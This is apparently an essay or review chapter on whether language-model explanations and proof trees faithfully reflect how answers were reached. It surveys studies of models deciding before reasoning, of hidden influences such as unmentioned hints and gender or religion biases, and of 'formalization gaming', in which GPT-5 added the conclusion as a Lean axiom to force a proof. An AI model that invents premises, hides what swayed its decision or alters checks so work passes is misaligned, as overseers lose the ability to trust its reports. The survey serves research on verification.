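The best-known terms for this view come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he observed that people rarely think in the order that logic prescribes and often skip steps that a complete argument would need. He left the study of actual thinking to psychology and argued that the theory of knowledge should build a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same result. He did not consider it an objection to a reconstruction that nobody actually thought that way. He called the setting in which a thinker finds a theorem the context of discovery, and the setting in which the thinker presents it to the public the context of justification. Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is much older than these names.

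According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most philosophers take the distinction to separate conceiving a theory from assessing the support for it. Karl Popper held that how an idea occurs to someone is a question for psychology and has no bearing on whether the idea can be justified. Later philosophers replied that discovery also involves reasoning, which people can do well or badly. But they agreed that a good method of finding ideas doesn't guarantee correct ones.

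Reichenbach supports the third view less than his vocabulary suggests. He required a rational reconstruction to correspond to actual thinking, and believed that people recognize in it what they really meant. A proof tree unrelated to how the system reached its answer might still justify it, but wouldn't be a rational reconstruction in his sense.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies the third view to people who take advice from AI. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a single decision only if it helps them verify the answer, and that faithfulness matters much less. For example, if a program reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can confirm the answer by following the path, however the program found it.

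Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results were known, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

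### Deciding first and saying so

If a system is going to justify its answers afterward, it can at least do so openly. Jacovi and Goldberg propose an order for text classifiers that they call predict-select-verify. With x for the text, ŷ for the label and h for the mask that marks the selected words:

- ŷ = Predict(x)
- h = Select(x), chosen so that Predict(h ⊙ x) = ŷ

The predictor reads the whole text and decides on a label. The selector then picks some of the words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same label when it reads only those. In the museum example, the system would answer "no" after reading everything, including the friend's opinion. It would then pick premises 4, 5 and 6 and confirm that they lead to "no" by themselves.

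This order guarantees that the selected text supports the decision and is enough to produce it, but not that the reasons came first or include everything that influenced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly say that the selected text did not cause the decision. They still call the selection "faithful by construction", meaning only that the system really performs these steps in this order. The component that answers has seen the whole input, unlike the solver in Lyu and colleagues' system.

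A dominant selector can't influence the answer because the answer is already fixed. Answering first also doesn't reduce accuracy. In the published results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, Lei and colleagues' system, which selects text before answering, made 22 percent more errors on film reviews than a similar classifier that read them in full.

However, the test verifies only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other, and they can be consistent but wrong. The single word "nice" would pass as evidence that the review of the book holder is positive. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that such trivial evidence is of little use, and suggest selecting words that show why the model chose one label over another. In one of their examples, a model labeled a news report about faulty Siemens phones as technology when the right label was business. The model chose business when given the report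 without its headline, but adding just the headline word "Siemens" switched the label to technology.

Zheng and colleagues object that a text with most of its words blanked out is unlike the text a classifier normally reads, so the classifier's output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by also training on randomly blanked texts. The deeper disagreement is about order, since Zheng and colleagues want the reasons to come before the decision. Their selector would act as an "unbiased evidence collector" and pass on everything relevant, and the classifier would then weigh the evidence for each label. In the museum example, such a selector would pass on all six premises.

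Their proposal would give readers more information, but only if people can confirm that the selector is unbiased. The graduate students in their study could hardly predict what a selector would pick. Predict-select-verify avoids this problem because it offers a weaker guarantee.

### What a reader has to check

The third view requires someone to establish that the premises are true and that each step follows. It is not enough for the model's answers to be consistent with each other. A program can check the steps of a formal proof, but steps in ordinary language are less precise, and people disagree about which ones are good enough.

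Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, wrote a standard for judging them. It applies to a decomposition, which is a hypothesis together with the two or three premises offered in support of it. Annotators give scores from 1 to 5 for the following properties, most of which come from informal logic, the study of everyday argument:

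- **Relevance:** whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the hypothesis. "Birds have wings" is more relevant to whether birds can fly than "the Earth has oxygen".
- **Acceptability:** whether a premise is true.
- **Redundancy:** whether a premise adds anything once the others are in place.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the premises together make it reasonable to believe the hypothesis.

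Sufficiency is the overall score, and a decomposition passes if it scores 4 or 5. More than 30 rules link this score to the others. For example, if a premise scores 3 or lower on any other property, sufficiency can be at most 4. The standard allows minor gaps, so a passing step may not be strictly valid.

One failed decomposition, which the annotators gave a 2, was for the hypothesis that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't establish that erosion widened the canyon.

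Four of the researchers used detailed rules to score about 1,000 decompositions that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written, some for school science questions and the rest for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. Before discussing their scores, they agreed on 79 percent of the decompositions. They disagreed on the rest mostly because one of them had missed a rule or a flaw. The annotators of Entailer's training data, who had much vaguer instructions, agreed 70 percent of the time.

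Only 27 percent of the decompositions passed. Nearly half contained an irrelevant premise, and over a third contained a redundant one.

The language models wrote all of these premises to support a given hypothesis, which was sometimes a wrong answer. On the science questions, no decomposition of a wrong answer passed. This supports the third view, because a thorough check caught the wrong answers even though the premises were written to support them. However, the annotators could probably tell which answers were wrong and may have looked harder for flaws in their decompositions. On HotpotQA, some decompositions of wrong answers passed because the annotators did not check whether the premises were true.

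Automatic checkers were less reliable. Weir and colleagues compared them on a 100-point scale that penalizes accepting a bad step more heavily than rejecting a good one. GPT-4, with the annotators' rules in its prompt, scored 59 on science and 53 on HotpotQA. The best checker, a small model trained on GPT-4's judgments, scored 66 and 56. Entailer's model scored 48 and 38.

Better checking still helped a system find answers. When the researchers added checkers trained on GPT-4's judgments to TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE, its accuracy on EntailmentBank questions rose from 72.8 to 79.2 percent. GPT-4 also rated TREEWISE's trees higher, but that may only mean the checkers had learned GPT-4's preferences.

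### When one sound proof is enough

The third view is strongest for closed deductive problems, where the premises are given and consistent and the answer follows from them. Adding premises to a valid proof can't make it invalid, so no omitted premise can overturn the conclusion. A biased selector can affect only which valid proof the system finds, as in the ProofWriter puzzles. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), for example, a language model settled nine open conjectures, and the program Lean checked the proofs. A mathematician can accept them without knowing how the model found them. However, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question, and in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), only about 43 percent of the proved statements matched.

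Even in a maze, whether a path lets a reader check the answer depends on the question. A path to an exit proves that there is a way out, but one dead end doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't answer this, because the answer also depends on the paths to the others.

### When the evidence has to be weighed

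Many decisions are more like the maze with three exits, because the right answer depends on how the considerations compare. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. A program wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights are accurate, but a reader who sees nothing else will probably accept the wrong label.

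Suppose a model screens applicants for a team that builds payment software. One applicant has ten years' experience of this work but has never used the team's programming language. The model could build either of these trees:

| | Tree for an interview | Tree for a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from the application | The applicant has written payment software for ten years. | The applicant has never used the team's programming language. |
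| General premise | People with long experience of similar work usually do well. | People who have to learn a new language usually start slowly. |
| Conclusion | The applicant would probably do well. | The applicant would probably start slowly. |
| Decision | Interview | Reject |

All four premises can be true together, and each conclusion is reasonable given the premises above it. The right decision depends on how much a slow start matters compared with ten years of experience, and neither tree includes that comparison.

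A defender of checking could reply that the last step fails in both trees, since a slow start alone doesn't justify a rejection. But by that standard, a tree could justify a hiring decision only if it included every important consideration and how much each one counts. The reader would have to go through the whole application to confirm that nothing was missing, so the tree would save little work. Fok and Weld mention a partial remedy that takes less work, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options and a person makes the decision.

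Suppose the model builds the first tree for an applicant named Neila and the second for an applicant named Neil, and their applications are otherwise identical. A reader couldn't discover this by checking either tree. Neil could dispute the premises of his rejection, but he would never learn that his name made the difference.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found influences of this kind in the free-form reasoning of seven language models. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as gender, and compared the decisions. They reported an influence only if the model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing gender.

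They also tested loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the first, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving the second. Neither response mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The effects are small, and a language model wrote the altered applications, so some edits may have changed more than the intended attribute.

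### Predicting the next case

Someone who relies on a model repeatedly also wants to know what it will do in similar cases. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help with this and limit their argument to single decisions.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanations help predict its answers. One model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. An explanation's source therefore affected how well it predicted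 behavior, and checking only its premises and steps would not reveal this.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every model that made predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. The first explanation is a coherent argument that a reader could accept, but it gives the wrong prediction for the second case.

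Explanations may help less outside such structured choices. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behavior and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. For the two Qwen models it tested, explanations did not improve other models' predictions. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weaker models predict but made stronger models less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

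## Whether language models settle on an answer before they reason

The critics assume that a selector already has an answer when it starts choosing premises. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly on chain of thought. They find that models settle on an answer before reasoning much more often on some kinds of question than on others.

### Influences that the reasoning omits

The oldest tests plant a hint in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought (as recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026).

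In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether models settle on an answer early. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. One of the science sets was OpenBookQA, which Tafjord and colleagues used to test Entailer.

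According to Young, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hints changed their answers, the models acknowledged them between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time.

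DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent this time, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Scores also depend on the scoring method: one method found acknowledgments in 69.7 percent of all the swayed responses, and another in 82.6 percent of the same responses.

These tests show that the reasoning can omit something that affected the answer. They don't show that the model had an answer before it reasoned. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a hint can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. They separated the two routes by pairing a question from one run with reasoning from another. With p for the probability of the hinted answer, x for the question, c for the reasoning, and a subscript h for the version with a hint, the average effects are:

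- Direct effect of the hint: p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- Effect through the reasoning: p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect through the reasoning was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The researchers tried to include only reasoning that didn't mention the hint, but their automatic judge caught just 31 percent of mentions, so some of the included reasoning probably did mention it.

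Even without that problem, testing whether the reasoning affects the answer can't rule out the mixed pattern that critics suspect in proof-tree systems. The hint could have given the model an early answer that then shaped the reasoning.

### The same question asked both ways

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", filtered so that the correct answer to exactly one question in each pair was yes. They collected 10 responses to each question from each of 15 leading models.

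In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. In a larger sample of 200 responses to each question, it answered no to the first question 198 times and to the second 126 times.

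The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched its general bias toward answering yes or no on that type of comparison. Reasoning models generally had lower rates of unfaithful pairs, but none reached zero. The rate was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

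In a median of 52 percent of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but kept the same line of argument, for example by giving the same film two release dates. The change in wording might simply have led it to recall different facts. In a median of 18 percent, it kept the same facts and argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces of the lean toward yes or no in the models' internal state before the reasoning began, though they regard this evidence as preliminary.

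### Interrupting current reasoning models

Reasoning models write much more than the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, so they have more chances to change their answers. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped several reasoning models after every sentence and asked for an answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model kept throughout the answer it gave before its first sentence.

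| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 93.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 50.3 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 88.4 |
| Math with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 8.0 |

The paper's title describes tool choice well but math poorly. Even for tool choice, an unchanged answer shows only that the reasoning didn't alter it that time. The model may have been checking the answer and might have dropped it if the check had failed.

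Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes, simple programs that predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probes were accurate from the beginning. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in an answer stayed at or above 90 percent from start to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote.

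On a recall question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90 percent before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's first prediction was an answer that was right only for an older version. The prediction changed at about the point where the written reasoning mentioned the difference between versions.

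Whether a question needs reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes on MMLU-Redux and found that the answer was generally easier to read at the start in larger models. A more capable model may therefore have an early answer to a question that a weaker one has to work through.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a case in which, by its measure, the answer was available early less than 5 percent of the time and emerged gradually over the reasoning steps.

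### Reading an early answer and changing it

A probe can show that an answer is present in a model before it reasons, but not that the model uses that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this by trying to change the early answer. They studied five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models were trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length as reasoning models are.

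The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a statement fits a short description of how some objects are ordered. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last moment before the reasoning began. From 500 training questions per task, they built a probe as follows:

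- w = μ_yes − μ_no
- score = cos(x, w)

Here μ_yes is the average activation on questions that the model went on to answer yes, and μ_no is the average for those it answered no. For a new question with activations x, the score measures how closely x points in the direction w, and a high score predicts a yes.

They measured the probes by AUC ("area under the curve"). If we pick one question that the model will answer yes and one that it will answer no, the AUC is the probability that the probe scores the first higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

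For each model and task, they also took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning, first with an ellipsis and then with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. In the table, the gain is an average over the five models, and the other columns give the lowest and highest results among them.

| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | Probe AUC | Answers changed without reasoning, % | Answers changed by misleading reasoning, % |
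|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social judgments | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms and social judgments, the probes could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before the models started writing, and reasoning hardly affected accuracy. On logical deduction, reasoning helped most and the probes were weakest, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote. The relationship between probe performance and the benefit of reasoning is loose, because reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes were fairly strong.

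Removing the reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had formed their answers before reasoning. But it shows only that the models could reach the same answers without the reasoning, and they may still have relied on it when it was there. The last column shows that reasoning can also change an early answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, misleading reasoning overturned more than half of every model's answers.

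To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers tried to steer the model from a correct answer toward the wrong one by adding a multiple of w to its activations, or subtracting one, as it wrote its response. For comparison, they added random directions of the same length. Strong pushes in a random direction also changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model had started guessing. Steering along w changed more answers in every combination of model and task, and the difference was largest in the biggest models.

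However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model toward the word "yes" or "no" at the end rather than from changing an answer it had settled on earlier. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. They also doubt that w represents an answer itself. It seems to represent a general idea, such as "impossible", that determines the answer to a particular question.

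### A weaker effect in one reasoning model, and a stronger one in two others

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than in the other models. Steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly in the text they write, but add that their steering method may not suit such models.

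Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, support the second explanation. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 in every case. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the direction of the push. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. They left GPT-OSS-20B out of the steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network, needs a different technique.

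In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the decisions that steering toward tool use reversed in this set of tasks. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify using the tool.

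These results show that some reasoning models can form an early decision that shapes what they write. But the results come from choosing whether to use a tool, where Datta and colleagues found the fewest changes of answer, so the effect may be much weaker on problems that require calculation. This steering also continued until the model gave its decision.

### Two ways the reasoning fails

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the model's premises were true and whether its conclusion followed from them. They had predicted two kinds of failure.

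In the first, which they call confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. When steering pushed a model toward calling a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi plausible, the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which would make the sentence plausible if it were true.

In the second kind of failure, non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One puzzle stated that a sports car is older than a jeep and the jeep is older than a wagon. The model correctly deduced that the sports car is older than the wagon, then concluded that the sports car could be the newest of the three. Steering also acted on the final answer, so this failure is weaker evidence that the model settled on an answer early than an invented premise, which appears before the conclusion.

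In a random sample of 200 judgments, 47 were confabulation (a false premise), 40 were non-entailment (a conclusion that didn't follow), and 108 were both. The combined failure became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of it probably reflects general damage to the model's reasoning. When the judge classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues found something like the second failure in a model that had not been steered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one example with n = 2, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 up. Its final answer, that only n = 1 works, was correct, but nothing it wrote proved this.

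### What a structured design would prevent

All of these experiments used free-form text, so what they imply for proof trees is an inference. If a language model inside a proof-tree system has an early answer, the structure limits how it can act on it:

| Fault | A solver, or an inference model that doesn't receive the question | A selector that can only pick labeled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion doesn't follow from true premises | Prevented by a solver, made harder by an inference model | Not prevented |
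| The model invents a premise | Not prevented | Made much harder |
| The model chooses only the true premises that suit its answer | Not prevented | Not prevented |

A solver given the order of the three vehicles could not conclude that the sports car is the newest. An inference model that doesn't receive the question has no early answer of its own to justify, though it can still draw a wrong conclusion, as it did in the Gary puzzle.

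A selector that outputs only sentence labels can't use the claim that Messi plays basketball unless the context already contains it. This probably explains why Selection-Inference almost never used invented facts on the science questions. A solver alone doesn't prevent invented facts, since it would accept a false density for a pear.

Neither restriction affects the museum selector, which picks true or at least supplied sentences that lead validly to its early answer. Cox and colleagues could hardly have observed this fault, because they only steered models from correct answers toward wrong ones, and a wrong answer to a question with one right answer can't follow validly from true premises. The fault can occur more easily in social judgments. One steered model called telling on people appropriate because it is "also known as whistleblowing" and protects others. The judge counted this as a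 false premise, but it could also be a one-sided choice of the most favorable kind of telling.

The closest evidence of selective argument comes from question pairs in which the models tested by Arcuschin and colleagues kept the same facts but argued differently. But one of the two answers in each pair was wrong, so at least one argument contained a mistake. A model that chose between two sound-looking arguments would be harder to detect.

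How often a selector settles on an answer before it reasons probably depends on the questions. The school science questions used to test Selection-Inference and Entailer resemble those on which Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning seldom changed the answer. They also leave a selector more room to choose premises selectively. ProofWriter's puzzles leave little room for this and are closer to logical deduction, where early answers were harder to find.

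## Whether a separate translation step keeps the answer out of the premises

A solver computes its answer from the formalization, so a language model that has already reached an answer can influence the result only through what it writes there. It might state that answer as a premise, or word one of the problem's own premises so that the answer follows immediately. An obvious precaution is to translate the problem in one step and prove the conclusion from that translation in a later step.

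A model may mistranslate a problem because it has already settled on an answer, or because it has made an ordinary mistake, such as confusing "above" with "below". An ordinary mistake could lead to any answer or to none. The answer influenced the translation if the model would have translated the problem differently when aiming at another answer. Both kinds of error can produce a valid proof from a false premise, so telling them apart requires evidence about when the errors occur and which answers they favor.

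### Lean and 303 logic problems

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for distorted translations in proofs written for Lean, a program that checks proofs in a formal language. The user states a theorem and a set of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean then accepts a proof of the theorem only if the theorem follows from those axioms.

Kim and colleagues call a formalization "faithful" if its axioms match the English premises, which Lean can't check. They use the word to describe the translation, not what caused the answer. Their term "formalization gaming" covers any departure from the English that lets a proof succeed where an accurate translation would have failed. Because this definition depends only on the outcome, it includes accidental mistranslations as well as those made to get the proof through.

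They tested an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, whose problems take three to five steps. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model must report whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The models attempted every problem three times in each of these conditions:

- **Free answer.** The model writes the axioms, theorem and proof in a single pass and chooses its own verdict.
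- **Assigned answer.** The model must prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, or report failure.
- **Nudged answer.** This is the same task with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough, and without an example of reporting failure.
- **Two stages.** A first call translates the premises and the conclusion and leaves the proof blank. A second call receives this translation along with the English text and fills in the proof.

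In every condition, a model whose code failed to run received Lean's error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

### A single pass

When the models could answer freely, their "True" and "False" verdicts were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. They answered "Uncertain" in 27 to 43 percent of cases.

The assigned answers are a harder test because they give the model a reason to bend its translation. In FOLIO, the conclusion is true in 72 of the 203 problems. A model told to prove every conclusion true should therefore fail on the other 131, or 64.5 percent. The actual failure rates were close to that, and the same holds for runs that assigned "False":

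| Assigned answer | Problems where it is wrong, % | GPT-5 failures, assigned / nudged, % | DeepSeek-R1 failures, assigned / nudged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 64.5 | 65.7 / 61.7 | 64.4 / 61.6 |
| False | 69.5 | 72.2 / 67.9 | 71.8 / 67.7 |

If the models had routinely forced proofs, they would have failed much less often. The nudge lowered the failure rates by about three or four percentage points, so it may have produced a few forced proofs. These rates are totals, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel out. But models also rarely proved both answers to the same problem. After Kim and colleagues removed faulty problems, this happened on at most four FOLIO problems in any condition.

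An automated judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong verdicts from the single-pass runs and rated the translation accurate in 95. A valid proof from accurate axioms shouldn't reach a wrong verdict, so in each of these cases either the problem was faulty, the judge missed an error, or the model reported something other than what it had proved. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label. They also describe a DeepSeek-R1 run in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the change of meaning. The model's reasoning reached "Uncertain", but its final answer was "True", and the right answer was "False".

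The other 29 wrong verdicts came from translations the judge rated inaccurate. These made up 17 of the 49 errors in the nudged runs but only 12 of the 75 in the other runs. The models may have distorted their translations under pressure, but the nudge also included a hint that a literal translation might not work, so they may just have been following it. Only two of the 29 translations included the conclusion as an axiom, while 11 added a piece of common knowledge.

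The numbers are small and the judge is unreliable. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found six errors it had missed and some false alarms. Correct verdicts can also rest on bad translations, so the 94 to 98 percent shows that the models rarely proved the wrong thing but doesn't show how well they translated.

### Two stages

Separating translation from proof made the verdicts worse. On FOLIO, GPT-5 gave 111 wrong "True" or "False" verdicts over three runs, compared with 21 when it did both steps in a single pass. DeepSeek-R1 gave 72, compared with 20. In most of these cases the right answer was "Uncertain".

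The prompt for the second stage told the model not to change the axioms, but nothing prevented it from doing so. Kim and colleagues compared the two versions afterward and found that GPT-5 had added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. They analyzed 105 of these, leaving out two that involved faulty problems:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises left out | 17 |
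| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others, so that anything follows | 12 |
| A mistranslated statement | 2 |
| Something the judge considered harmless | 2 |

The 59 cases are the study's best evidence of bending the premises to fit the answer, because a model that writes the theorem it has to prove into the axioms has not misread a premise. GPT-5 also seems to have added axioms mostly after an ordinary proof had failed. It added them to 88 problems, and for 73 of these it did so in some runs but not others. On those 73, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

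The design may have encouraged this. The second stage could edit the axioms but couldn't send a poor translation back to the first stage, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Its prompt also included only an example of a successful proof, while the prompt for free answers included an example of answering "Uncertain".

DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs, so added axioms can't explain its extra errors. Kim and colleagues trace them to the first stage, where the model mistranslated premises. Many of the mistranslations look like ordinary mistakes, because the translations varied from run to run. In one run, the model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person, and in another as a claim about everyone. Over three runs, the two-stage method gave the same verdict each time on only about 70 percent of FOLIO problems,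 compared with more than 90 percent for the single-pass method.

The single pass may have been steady because the models were free to work out the answer first and then write axioms that agreed with it. The first-stage prompt, by contrast, told them to translate without predicting the answer. An early answer would usually have been right, which would have made the translation look accurate and stable. The experiment does not rule this out, but it is equally possible that planning the proof helped the models notice ambiguous premises.

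### The medals in Tokyo

Case 177, a FOLIO problem, shows how the two models handled the same gap. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics, and the correct answer is "True". A strict proof needs a rule that a country that wins the most medals in a city wins the most at the Games held there, but the premises don't state this rule.

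| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise as translated | The US won the most medals in the location Tokyo. | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics. |
| Conclusion as translated | The US won the most medals at the event, the last Olympics. | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics. |
| Second stage | Adds the conclusion as an axiom | Changes nothing |
| Proof accepted by Lean | Yes | Yes |
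| Final answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 translated the premise accurately but couldn't derive the conclusion from it. It then added the conclusion itself as an axiom, rather than the missing rule, which most readers would accept. The proof passed Lean's check, but GPT-5 still answered "Uncertain" and described the extra axiom as illegitimate. So not all of the 107 runs with added axioms can be counted as forced answers.

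DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as the conclusion, which left nothing to prove. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but the translation used it anyway. The judge didn't flag the translation. Scored on answers alone, DeepSeek-R1 was right and GPT-5 was wrong, even though GPT-5's translation was better and GPT-5 disavowed its shortcut.

It is harder to say whether DeepSeek-R1 changed the premise to suit the conclusion. The remark in its reasoning shows that it had worked out how the translation would affect the proof. But most people would take a statement that a country won the most medals in Tokyo to be about the Olympics, so the model may have chosen that reading because it was the natural one. One could test this by asking the model to translate the same premise alongside a conclusion that requires "Tokyo" to mean the city rather than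 the event.

### What a lock on the axioms would stop

A program could enforce the rule that GPT-5 broke. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes such checks on Lean code that language models wrote for a long mathematical proof. One check lists every axiom that the proof depends on, and it found only the three standard axioms of classical mathematics. A separate program confirms that the theorem is identical to a target stated elsewhere. In Kim and colleagues' problems the premises are axioms, so a check would have to compare the final list of axioms with the list from the first stage and reject any difference.

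| Failure | Would the lock stop it? |
|---|---|
| The second stage adds the conclusion or a contradiction | Yes |
| The second stage adds common knowledge that the problem left out | Yes, including in cases where a reader would allow it |
| The first stage translates a premise as the conclusion | No, because the lock protects the bad translation |
| The first stage mistakes "someone" for "everyone" | No |
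| The model reports an answer that differs from what it proved | No |

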